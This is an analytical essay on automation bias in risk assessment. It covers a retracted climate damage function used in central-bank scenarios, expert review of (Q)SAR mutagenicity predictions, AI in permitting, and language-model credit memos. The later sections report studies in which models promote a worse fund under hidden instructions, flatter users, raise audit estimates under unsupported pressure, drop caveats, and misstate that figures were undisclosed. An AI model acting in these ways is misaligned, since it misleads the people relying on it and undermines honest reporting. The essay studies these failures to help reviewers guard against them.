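Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published a damage function in *Nature* on 17 April 2024. They used past data on regions within countries to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect growth, including effects that appear years later. The NGFS adopted the function that November in Phase V, the fifth version of its long-term scenarios. ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios* puts the resulting losses at two to four times those in the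 previous version. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* puts them at 15 percent of world output by 2050 and 30 percent by 2100. Ortec Finance, among other vendors, built the Phase V damages into its climate analysis software for financial institutions.

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang noted that the study projected a 62 percent loss of world output by 2100, about three times earlier estimates. When they removed one country, Uzbekistan, the result was consistent with previous research. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the Uzbek figures for 1995–1999 came from a different source from the later ones and had been converted with the wrong kind of exchange rate, so the economy appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000. In the second critique, Christof Schötz argued that the study had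 treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they were and had therefore understated its uncertainty.

Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, added statistical controls and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The estimated loss of income by mid-century fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. Because they made these changes together, the small drop doesn't show how much the Uzbek error alone had affected the estimate. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revised analysis still missed correlations between distant regions with linked economies. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, planning to submit a new version.

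A third critique came from Hopper, writing for the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, he argued that the study exaggerated damages by adding up delayed effects over too many years. Banks have an interest in lower damage estimates, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. Pielke writes in *Too Big to Fail* that Hopper says he sent his paper to the lead author and *Nature*'s editors and never heard back.

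The NGFS kept Phase V available. After the August critiques, it posted a notice on the scenarios' page that described the effect on the results as limited. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind, listed the outputs that did not depend on the paper, and promised a new method with the next long-term scenarios at the end of 2026. It also announced an independent scientific advisory committee. The network listed no new long-term scenarios among its publications between early April and late October 2026.

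Roger Pielke Jr., who had studied the Grand Forks flood, objected that users would presumably carry on as before (*A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, 2025). The EDHEC Climate Institute replied to critics of the field that its own estimates, from different data, had the same sign and order of magnitude. This agreement supports the view that climate damage is serious, but it does little to help a bank choose between 6 and 31 percent.

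There is little public evidence of what individual banks did next. The damage was probably smaller than the number of users suggests, because many official exercises had used older scenarios. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists stress tests by the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and four other authorities, all based on Phases II to IV. The US Federal Reserve left the network in January 2025, but that was months before *Nature* published the critiques.

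### Good and bad reasons to follow a shared figure

Relying on the estimate was usually reasonable before August 2025. It had passed peer review at a leading journal, and a network of central banks had selected it. Nobody could expect a bank analyst to find an exchange-rate error in Uzbek data from the 1990s that the journal's reviewers had missed.

The estimate was much higher than most earlier ones, which was a warning sign from the start, but there was a sensible argument for choosing it. *Understanding the economic losses from climate change*, an article in World Commerce Review, argues that a severe but plausible figure suits a test of financial risk, where underestimating the damage is the worse mistake. This justifies using the figure to test whether a bank would survive a bad outcome, but not treating it as the most likely outcome when pricing a mortgage. An analyst who did the latter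 without asking what the figure was for would have a much weaker defence.

After the notice in August, analysts could have kept using Phase V for quite different reasons. An analyst who did so without checking its status showed the weak form of automation bias, because the contrary evidence was easy to find. An analyst who read the critiques but assumed that the central banks must be right was closer to the strong form. A third analyst might have doubted the figure but used it because a supervisor's exercise required it. This is regulatory pressure, and training that analyst to be more sceptical would achieve nothing.

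A bank can tell these cases apart if its analysts record why they chose a scenario, when they last checked its source and whether anyone required them to use it. It can also run the calculation with both the new damage function and an older one. If the decision is the same with both, the bank can make it before economists resolve their disagreement. If a loan is acceptable with only one, the analyst should report this to whoever approves the loan, and to the supervisor if the supervisor chose the scenario.

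## Environmental permits, chemical safety and natural resources

Officials who sign environmental permits and toxicologists who clear chemicals work mostly from documents and often have weeks or months to decide. Little of the direct evidence on automation bias comes from this kind of work. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, calls the evidence from nuclear regulation limited because regulators there have only begun to use AI. Beck's experiment with emissions figures involved a similar task, but its participants were online workers. Drug toxicologists have recorded how often they change a model's prediction, though not under experimental conditions. Predictions of how permit officials or nuclear reviewers will treat AI output therefore have to rely mostly on evidence from aviation, medicine and lending.

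### Predicting whether an impurity damages DNA

Manufacturing a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it, such as unused ingredients and by-products. Some of these are mutagenic, meaning they cause mutations in DNA, and may cause cancer. In 2014 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, issued a guideline called M7 on finding and limiting them. Under M7, if a mutagenic impurity lacks adequate cancer data, a patient who takes the drug for more than ten years should get no more than 1.5 micrograms of the impurity a day. According to *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions*, that dose carries a theoretical extra cancer risk of 1 in 100,000.

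The usual laboratory check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and looks for mutations. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* explains that companies often can't isolate enough of an impurity to test it. M7 therefore lets them predict the result from the chemical's structure, a method called (Q)SAR, for (quantitative) structure–activity relationship. The UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* notes that such predictions also have a role under REACH, the European chemicals law.

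M7 calls for two kinds of model. A rule-based model searches for structural alerts, fragments that experts associate with mutations. A statistical model learns from chemicals with known Ames results. Either can also return an unclear result, or report that the chemical is "out of domain", meaning too unlike the chemicals the model was built on for a reliable prediction. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) sets out most of what follows from each result.

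| Models' results | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Both negative | Treats the impurity as non-mutagenic, with no further testing if the daily dose is 1 mg or less |
| At least one positive | Runs an Ames test or keeps the impurity below the limit, unless expert review overturns the prediction |
| One out of domain | Finds more evidence before treating the impurity as non-mutagenic |

An actual Ames result overrules the models. A chemist can't skip them, though, and clear an impurity just by looking at its structure.

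### What a reviewer may overturn

The guideline lets reviewers apply expert knowledge to "any positive, negative, conflicting or inconclusive prediction", provided they give a rationale, but it doesn't prescribe a strategy. When a chemical is outside a model's domain, EMA accepts three kinds of evidence: Ames results for similar chemicals, an expert's analysis of whether the structure could react with DNA, and a prediction from another validated model of the same kind that covers the chemical.

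In *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020) describe reviews of chemicals that a 2019 workshop had chosen because they were hard to predict. In one case, the rule-based model raised an alert because the body might convert the chemical into a mutagenic amine. The reviewers found that two close relatives of that amine had tested negative in several strains of bacteria, so they overturned the alert. The chemical's Ames result was negative, which agreed with their decision.

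In another case, the statistical model predicted with 58 percent confidence that a chemical was harmless, but the rule-based model had raised an alert about a fragment called an *N*-methylol group. None of the chemicals in the statistical model's training data contained that group, so its prediction had no bearing on the suspicious part of the molecule. The reviewers rejected the prediction, and the chemical turned out to be mutagenic. In both cases, the reviewers based their decision on a specific fragment and on whether the evidence behind the prediction covered it.

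Comparisons with similar chemicals can still mislead. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) describes an impurity that differed from the drug only by an added hydroxyl group, which is unreactive. The drug had tested negative, so the reviewers cleared the impurity too. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) poster by Scott, Kruhlak and colleagues gives an example where this reasoning would fail. The drug and the impurity shared the fragment that raised an alert, but only the drug had a surrounding structure that hindered the fragment's dangerous reaction.

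### How often review changes the prediction

The FDA has counted its own reviewers' changes at least twice. Amberg and colleagues report the first count, of 519 impurities in 2016–17. *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential*, from the software company Lhasa Limited, summarises a later count of 1,002 impurities.

| Change after expert review | 519 impurities | 1,002 impurities |
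|---|---|---|
| Any change | 13% | 26% |
| Positive predictions changed to negative | 4.2% | 24% |
| Negative predictions changed to positive | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Unclear predictions resolved | 72% | 91% |

The two counts differ almost sixfold in how often reviewers changed a positive prediction. The agency may have defined the starting prediction differently, so neither figure is a safe estimate for another regulator. In both counts, reviewers rarely changed a negative prediction. The most common reasons for a change in the later count, both of which a second toxicologist can check, were that the alert appeared in a different chemical setting from the training examples, or that those examples contained other alerts that could explain their results.

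Neither count shows whether the reviewers were right. Foster and colleagues compared reviews with Ames results for 17 of the workshop's chemicals, 8 of which were mutagenic. The two models combined gave 5 correct answers, 9 wrong and 3 unresolved, and review changed this to 11 correct, 5 wrong and 1 unresolved. The number of mutagens wrongly cleared fell only from 3 to 2. The better model, which was rule-based, got 8 right on its own, 3 fewer than after review. Foster and colleagues work for Lhasa, which sells both models. They warn against reading much into so few cases. The result is encouraging for difficult chemicals, but it can't show what review adds to a routine file.

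Lhasa's software now also suggests arguments for the reviewer to use. Cayley, Foster and colleagues found in *Assessing the utility of common arguments used in expert review* that a fairly small set of standard arguments could accurately resolve many combinations of predictions. This should make reviews quicker and more consistent. But a reviewer who pastes in the suggested argument has accepted a second automated output from the same supplier, and the file will look the same as if the reviewer had worked out the argument independently.

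### Two negatives and no further test

Amberg and colleagues also ran the models on company collections totalling 15,886 chemicals with known Ames results, about 17 percent of which were mutagenic. About 60 percent of the chemicals that both models predicted to be positive were mutagenic, compared with about 8 percent of those that both predicted to be negative.

If clearing a mutagen does ten times as much harm as needlessly controlling a harmless impurity, then by the earlier formula a reviewer should clear an impurity only when at least 90.9 percent sure that it is harmless. On the figures above, two negative predictions leave a 92 percent chance that it is harmless, which is just enough to clear it. Two positive predictions leave a 40 percent chance, so the reviewer would need evidence strong enough to multiply the odds that it is harmless by 15. Lhasa Limited's *ICH M7 Expert Review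 Workshop Webinar Presentation Slides* (2023) also advise that overturning two positives takes very strong evidence.

Out of 1,000 chemicals with two negative predictions, about 80 would be mutagenic. If reviewers changed 2.1 to 4.6 percent of the negatives, as the FDA's did, and every change was correct, they would catch 21 to 46 of the mutagens and miss the rest. This estimate is rough because the FDA's impurities may differ from the companies' chemicals and the Ames test is not perfectly repeatable. Still, two negatives end the testing for doses up to 1 mg, which is more than 600 times the limit for a mutagen, although separate guidelines also restrict impurities in general.

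The rule also creates a selective labels problem. Companies test many of the impurities that the models flag and few of those that they clear, so reviewers mostly learn about false alarms. A regulator could correct this by paying for Ames tests on a random sample of impurities that both models cleared.

M7 at least separates "negative" from "out of domain". An earlier analysis, which Amberg and colleagues cite, found that 18 percent of the impurities in drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 had an out-of-domain result. Companies resolved 70 percent of these with expert knowledge, tested or controlled 21 percent and ran another model on 6 percent. They did nothing more for the remaining 3 percent, in effect treating the lack of a prediction as a negative result.

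### AI in environmental permitting

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to analyse and publish the likely effects of major projects before approving them. *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, lists the Department of Energy, the Federal Permitting Council and the Air Force among the agencies that have invested in technology for this work. Minnesota is trying AI in environmental permitting, and California is trying it in permitting for rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires. The Department of the Interior says AI has already streamlined its environmental reviews, and a departmental order requires a "human-in-the-loop".

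Much of the federal work uses PermitAI, a set of tools from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). One tool searches more than 140,000 documents from past reviews. *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes how PNNL and OpenAI tested whether AI agents could also draft sections of impact statements. Nineteen experts built 102 drafting tasks from the published statements of 19 agencies. PNNL calls the results promising but says the systems still need human oversight. Its announcement gives no error rates, so an agency can't use it to decide how much checking a draft needs.

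What the official has to check depends on the step.

| Step | What the AI does | What the official should check |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Finds earlier reviews and decisions | Whether the earlier sites resemble this one, and whether the search missed any |
| Public comments | Groups and summarises them | Whether a rare but important objection has disappeared |
| Drafting | Takes facts from source documents and writes a section | Whether each source exists, supports the claim and applies to this site, and what the draft leaves out |

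In PNNL's drafting test, the agents cite their sources, so an official can follow a link from a sentence to the original document. These links make it easier to catch a false statement about a wetland, but they don't help if the draft never mentions the wetland, because there is no sentence to check.

Practitioners disagree about how much to use AI in environmental reviews. A 2026 presentation to NAEP, an American association of environmental professionals, describes AI as acceptable for formatting and, with review, for summarising large datasets. It calls drafting full NEPA sections, the task that PNNL tested, "frivolous", because environmental review depends on the specific site rather than on general patterns. This objection seems too strict for a description of existing roads, but it is fair for AI-generated conclusions about a project's effects.

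Human oversight also takes staff. Beveridge & Diamond note that agencies are cutting jobs while the government pushes for faster reviews. Writing for the advocacy group PEER in *Interior's New Strategic Plan*, Whitehouse and Rosenthal (2026) similarly complain that Interior's plan promotes AI while threatening the department's professional workforce.

None of the errors publicly reported in 2025 and 2026 is a confirmed AI error in a permit, though some come close. *Phantom science* (Parsons, 2026) describes a government report, the basis for a major project, whose reference list was full of studies that don't exist. All of them supported the developers' case that the project would do no environmental damage. Parsons suspects that AI wrote the report but doesn't identify the report, so nobody else can check. In May 2025 critics found errors, probably from AI tools, in the White House's "Make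 America Healthy Again" report on public health. In November 2026 an expert witness for Canada in a climate lawsuit brought by young people admitted using ChatGPT to help compile sources and failing to validate one of them (The Energy Mix, *Expert’s Credibility Questioned After AI-Generated Sources Surface in Youth Climate Trial*, 2026).

Omissions may also be a bigger legal risk for agencies than they used to be. According to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*, opponents of US projects now spend less effort disputing an agency's methods and more proving that it ignored concrete evidence. If an official signs a draft that leaves out a survey in the agency's own files, opponents could use the omission as that proof.

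### When no flag looks like good news

Stein examines this danger in nuclear safety, where regulators may spend months on one application. An AI tool could compare the application with the regulations and flag anything that seems missing or inconsistent. Stein worries that after months or years of reliable service, reviewers will treat the absence of a flag as evidence that there is no problem, which would lead to omission errors.

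A missing flag is sometimes evidence that a section is sound. Suppose 10 percent of an application's sections contain a problem, and the tool flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the sound ones. An unflagged section then has only a 2.3 percent chance of containing a problem, and a reviewer can reasonably spend less time on it. But suppose a new reactor design brings problems of a kind the tool can't recognise, so it flags sections with these problems no more often than sound ones. An unflagged section then still has a 10 percent chance of containing a problem, but it looks the same on the reviewer's screen as in the first case.

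The drug guideline deals with this by requiring models to warn users when there is too little information for a reliable prediction. A nuclear screening tool could similarly list the requirements it checked, those it couldn't check and the documents it failed to read. Stein asks that tools display their limits prominently, which would serve the same purpose.

In slow review, several people examine an application, have time to think, and must justify their conclusions in writing. Stein argues that none of these advantages is enough. Each person may assume that someone else checked the AI's work, and an earlier experiment found that teams were no better than individuals at noticing events that automation had failed to flag. Written reasons offer little protection if the reviewer copies them from the AI.

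Stein relies mainly on medical research for numbers. In one randomised study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while deliberately biased advice lowered it by 11.3. Adding explanations made no significant difference to that loss. The study shows that bad advice can reduce accuracy more than good advice improves it, but a clinician reading a short case description is in a very different position from an engineer who has six months and a team.

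Stein's proposals therefore go further than the nuclear evidence, as he more or less acknowledges by calling the paper anticipatory. He proposes that a qualified reviewer assess the most safety-critical findings before seeing the AI's conclusions, that staff do some reviews without AI to keep their skills, and that regulators track how many planted errors reviewers catch.

Applicants are starting to use AI as well. Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a trial in which AI helped write a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis. If the applicant's tool and the regulator's tool have similar blind spots, the regulator's tool may miss a hazard that the applicant's tool left out. The pressure to save time is strong. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, projects that a new process would shorten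 US nuclear reviews by 65 percent and save up to 77 percent of the labour. Before accepting such a figure, a regulator should ask how many hours of independent checking it includes.

### Timber permits in Romania

Romania's control of its timber trade has the same weakness on a much larger scale. Orenstein (2025), in *Using AI to Assess and Manage Environmental Risk*, reports that the government issues more than 400,000 timber transport permits a month. Each application needs four photographs of the load, so the country's 200 reviewers had about 1.6 million photographs to check each month, or 8,000 each. A reviewer who did nothing else for 168 working hours would have about 75 seconds per photograph, so illegal loads could easily get through.

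The government then worked with Google and a local company on an AI system that can check the photographs and documents for 400,000 permits in three days. The system clearly solves the problem of volume. Orenstein gives no accuracy figures and does not say how often reviewers overrule the system, so it is unknown whether human judgement corrects its mistakes. She also cautions that her examples provide little evidence of whether the systems succeeded.

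Whether reviewers can catch the system's errors depends on which permits they still look at. If they see only the loads that the system flags, they can clear an honest haulier whose photograph was blurred, but they can't catch an illegal load that the system passed. Every override could be correct while stolen timber kept moving. Bangladesh has the same problem with a system that finds illegal brick kilns in satellite images and helps officers decide which to inspect. An officer who visits a flagged site will discover a false alarm, but nobody has a reason to visit a kiln that the system missed.

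Romania could estimate how many illegal loads the system misses by having inspectors stop a random sample of trucks that it had passed. The sample would need to be large, because even if inspectors checked 1,000 such loads and found nothing illegal, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or about 1,200 illegal loads a month.

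## Risk assessments written by language models

Suppose the bakery's bank has a language model write a three-page credit memo to go with the score. A loan officer can judge a 9 percent default estimate by checking how many borrowers with similar scores defaulted, but the memo has no such track record. It contains dozens of statements about revenue, debts and competitors, combined into an argument for refusing the loan. The bank may not know how often such memos are wrong, or even how to count errors when a memo leaves something out. The reasons given in the memo may have had little influence on the model's recommendation. The model may also write a different memo if the officer tells it which recommendation is expected.

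### Few wrong claims, many faulty memos

Errors are easier to count in investment memos, because a company's official filings show whether many of the claims are right. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos on 30 public companies. For each memo, the system could use only the company's filings and related documents for one quarter. A program then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents. The documents contradicted only 1.2 to 1.8 percent of each system's claims, but 37 to 41 percent of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

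If each of a memo's *n* claims had the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If errors occurred independently, 68 percent of the memos by OpenAI's Codex would contain at least one, given 63 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.77 percent. The actual figure was 37 percent because the errors came in clusters. A faulty Codex memo contained three contradicted claims on average, and 25 of its 360 memos contained six or more. An officer who finds one error in such a memo therefore has good reason to check the rest. DeepSeek's errors were more scattered, so its actual figure of 40 percent was close to the 43 percent expected if errors were independent.

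Spot checks are a poor way to clear a single memo. If one of its 50 claims is wrong, an officer who checks ten at random has a 20 percent chance of finding the error. Checking ten claims in each of 100 memos would cover 1,000 claims and give the bank a fair idea of the system's error rate.

Codex also stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. One memo on Home Depot made this error in three sections, although the earnings release reported comparable sales growth of 0.8 percent. A reviewer who reads "not disclosed" has a reason to stop looking, so this error can do more harm than an obviously odd number. Qwen made only two such errors, and Claude and DeepSeek made none.

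These counts give trivial and serious mistakes equal weight. People who reviewed 200 of the contradictions agreed with 188. The program also left 5 to 11 percent of claims unresolved, including some about events after the quarter had ended, so the true error rate may be higher. Luo and colleagues did not test whether readers would notice the errors. Some looked hard to notice, such as confusing operating cash flow with free cash flow. Beck's online workers missed most errors of that kind in emissions figures. A site assessment may be even harder to check, because there may be no official filing to compare it with.

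### Arguments for either answer

A memo can recommend the wrong decision even if every sentence in it is accurate. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested how much a chatbot could influence people's choice between two funds when one was certain to pay more. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and Fund B charged 6 units and 3 percent.

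For someone investing *x* units each period, the final payout is proportional to:

(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − management fee)

An investment of 100 gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for Fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 for Fund B, so Fund B pays more whatever the index does. Fund A is better for investments of 66 or less.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with a hidden instruction to promote one randomly chosen fund. Other participants received advice from a person who earned a commission if they chose a particular fund. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

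| Source of advice | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Telling investors that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. But they were not told which fund the bank would profit from, so a more specific warning might have worked better.

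People who chose well by themselves were also vulnerable to wrong advice. Among those who had invested enough for Fund B to be better, 88 percent chose correctly without advice, but only 48 percent did so when the neutral chatbot argued for Fund A. Some of those who chose correctly without advice may not have understood the problem, because picking the fund with the lower management fee gives the right answer for large investments.

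The investors were members of the public taking part online for small sums, not professionals. A banker who compares fees for a living would probably do the multiplication, so the effect may differ in size in a lending department.

In risk assessments, as in the experiment, checking a model's stated reasons may not reveal that it was told what to recommend. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly 99 percent of the time, so its instructions, not its analysis of the fees, determined which fund it recommended in the experiment. About 91 percent of the chatbots' conversations mentioned the fees, but an investor could have confirmed every fee without learning that the chatbot had been told to promote that fund. A bank can create the same problem by accident if a relationship manager asks a model for "a memo supporting approval" and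 the loan officer sees only the memo. The officer should be able to see the request as well.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises Shaw and Nave's broader theory, in which AI becomes a third mode of thinking beside intuition and deliberation. The term already appears in coverage of banking. *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) reports warnings from bank leaders and academics about AI's effects on banks' culture and governance.

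The three experiments behind the term used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help with each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation, on others.

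In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 percent when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles, but when they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80 percent of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

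Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, which involved 1,372 people, participants followed 73.2 percent of the wrong answers they received. The rate fell to 57.9 percent in a group who earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Because this group received both the money and the feedback, the result doesn't show which of them helped. If it was the feedback, a loan officer who waits two years to see a default will benefit much less.

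The 73.2 percent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of those who "surrendered" had presumably reached the same wrong answer themselves. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people without it got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is better evidence, because it compares people with and without the chatbot. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration and not a full account of how people use AI in practice.

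### Drafts in professional work

Three studies examine work closer to a risk reviewer's. The first, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), concerns people who look for faults in AI systems, not in company accounts. When a tool drafted their reports, they submitted 150 of 160 unedited. The median report grew from 16 words to 52. One participant admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when working with the AI.

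Analysts submitted 94 percent of the drafts unchanged. This agreement rate alone doesn't show that they relied too much on the model, because a good draft needs no edits. But it does mean that managers can no longer take a long, detailed memo as evidence that an analyst studied the file.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that AI enriched financial analysts' reports but did not always improve their decisions. The effect depended on the analysts' workload and on how much information they could process. This fits the evidence from loan officers at busy hours.

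Generated reports can state their assumptions better than professional reports do, which helps a reviewer. An assumption such as "sales recover by June" is easier to test than a polished conclusion. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), professional analysts wrote deeper and more coherent investment reports than AI agents did, but a Gemini agent scored highest on stating its assumptions, with only 2 on a four-point scale.

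### Flattery and pressure

Unlike a credit score, which is the same for every reader, a language model's answer may shift toward what the user seems to want, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved harm or deception (summarised in Powdthavee, 2026, *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*).

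Powdthavee expected the same with investors who were already keen on a fraudulent scheme. Seven models gave advice on legitimate, risky and fraudulent investments in 3,360 conversations, and 1,201 members of the public advised on the same investments. The models never endorsed a fraudulent scheme in their first reply, while 13 to 14 percent of the people did. Enthusiastic investors received slightly stronger warnings than neutral ones (4.64 against 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 5).

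The models differed more when the investor pushed back. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points, and in one conversation it dropped the warning and supplied a checklist for going ahead. Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger. The models endorsed the legitimate funds less often than people did (44 percent against 78), so some of their success against fraud may reflect general caution. The comparison with lay people doesn't show how the models would compare with a bank's fraud team.

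In professional work, the pressure often comes from a colleague and concerns a judgement less clear-cut than fraud. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine models as assistants to an auditor. In one case, a company had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management explained the gap with two items of $550,000 each, but its documents supported only one, so the right estimate was $1.4 million. After giving its estimate, the model received a message from the audit partner, a fellow auditor or the client's finance chief saying, without evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low.

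When the client asked for a lower figure, the models lowered their estimates in only 2 of 371 trials, and no GPT-6 or Claude model did so. But the GPT-6 and Claude models raised their estimates in 25 percent of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure and in 19 percent when a fellow auditor did, compared with 4 percent when a message only asked them to confirm or revise their estimates. When the partner asked, the rate ranged from 2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, nearly always raised or lowered their estimates as the partner asked.

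A hint of reward from the client made the models more resistant. The models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials when the client mentioned a possible job for the auditor, compared with 40 when the client mentioned an office move. Wang suggests that models behave alike where professional rules are explicit and differ where the rules leave room for judgement. The experiment covered only one kind of task and fairly mild pressure.

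Raising an estimate of bad debts is wrong if the evidence has not changed, even if the higher figure sounds prudent. At the bakery's bank, a credit manager might remark that a risk estimate looks low, receive a revised memo with a higher one, and take the revision as independent support, when the model has only repeated the manager's opinion and added reasons. To prevent this, the bank can have the model write its assessment before anyone gives it a view, and keep that version in the file. Any later change to the assessment should cite a new fact.

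### A warning that disappears from advice

A model may also leave out a caveat because of how the user phrases the request. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) gave four models data that showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. In one scenario, companies that had adopted AI had 15 percent lower labour costs on average. AI might have reduced the costs, or those companies might already have differed in size or industry.

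Some prompts asked for an academic examination of the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". Others asked for advice on what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as company size. Depending on the model, 91.7 to 100 percent of answers to the academic prompts were cautious, compared with 6.7 to 18.3 percent of answers to the advice prompts.

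Nearly all of the cautious advisory answers came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge another firm's experience. In the other five scenarios, users asked for a recommendation or for help presenting one, and only 1 answer in 200 was cautious. When Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice from the perspective of causal relationships, 73.3 to 100 percent of the new answers were cautious, depending on the model.

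The academic prompt mentioned causal relationships and the advisory prompt didn't, so that hint, rather than the difference between study and advice, may explain part of the gap. The near-absence of warnings in ordinary advice is the more important finding, because a manager is unlikely to supply the hint. All the prompts were in Japanese, all six scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, and one of the tested models graded the answers. Okumura blames training that rewards helpfulness, but the experiment didn't test why the models answered as they did.

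The same omission could easily affect an insurer. Suppose business owners with flood barriers make 30 percent fewer claims, and an underwriter asks a model to draft a proposal for a discount. These owners may also clear their drains and keep stock off the floor, so the barriers might account for only part of the difference. An underwriter who first asks the model "What else could explain this difference?" is more likely to learn about these other precautions than one who starts by asking for the proposal.

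A vague caveat such as "further analysis may be needed" would not have counted as caution in this experiment, and it is of little use to a reviewer because it fits any file. A stated probability is more useful because the bank can test it. If a model labels 200 claims "80 percent likely", about 160 should prove correct. Okumura cites research from 2022 in which models' confidence matched their accuracy to some extent but was too high on difficult tasks. Models have changed greatly since then, so a bank should test the probabilities given by the model it uses.

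In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to flatter users, to express uncertainty where it matters, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question. The company said at the time that its models should help users make their own best decisions. None of the experiments above was designed to test compliance with the Model Spec, but together they suggest that compliance is uneven. GPT-5 mini argued for the worse fund when told to, and GPT 5.5 left the causal warning out of 83 percent of its advisory answers, but the GPT-6 models never lowered an audit estimate to suit the client.

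### The same flood risk, written two ways

Suppose an underwriter has told a language model that a warehouse probably qualifies for standard insurance terms, and asks for a paragraph on its flood risk. The model might write something persuasive:

> The warehouse presents a low and well-managed flood risk. It lies outside the mapped floodplain, benefits from a modern flood wall and has no history of flooding. The evidence strongly supports your view that standard terms are appropriate, and we can recommend them with confidence.

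It could also write something that the underwriter can check:

> The 2018 flood map puts the warehouse just outside the area with a 1 percent annual chance of flooding. The floor is 0.2 metres above the mapped flood level (site survey, page 4), but the map's typical error is 0.4 metres, so the floor has roughly a 30 percent chance of being below the true flood level. The owner reports no flooding since buying the site in 2019. The survey, the owner's statement and the council's drainage log contain nothing about earlier years or the condition of the flood wall. The best argument against standard terms is that the drain behind the warehouse overflowed in 2021 (drainage log, entry 14). The provisional recommendation is to offer standard terms if an engineer finds the wall sound.

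Both paragraphs place the warehouse outside the floodplain, but only the checkable one shows how narrow the margin is. Its 30 percent figure is calculated from the height of the floor and the error in the map, so the underwriter can repeat the calculation, while the other paragraph gives no such basis for "with confidence."

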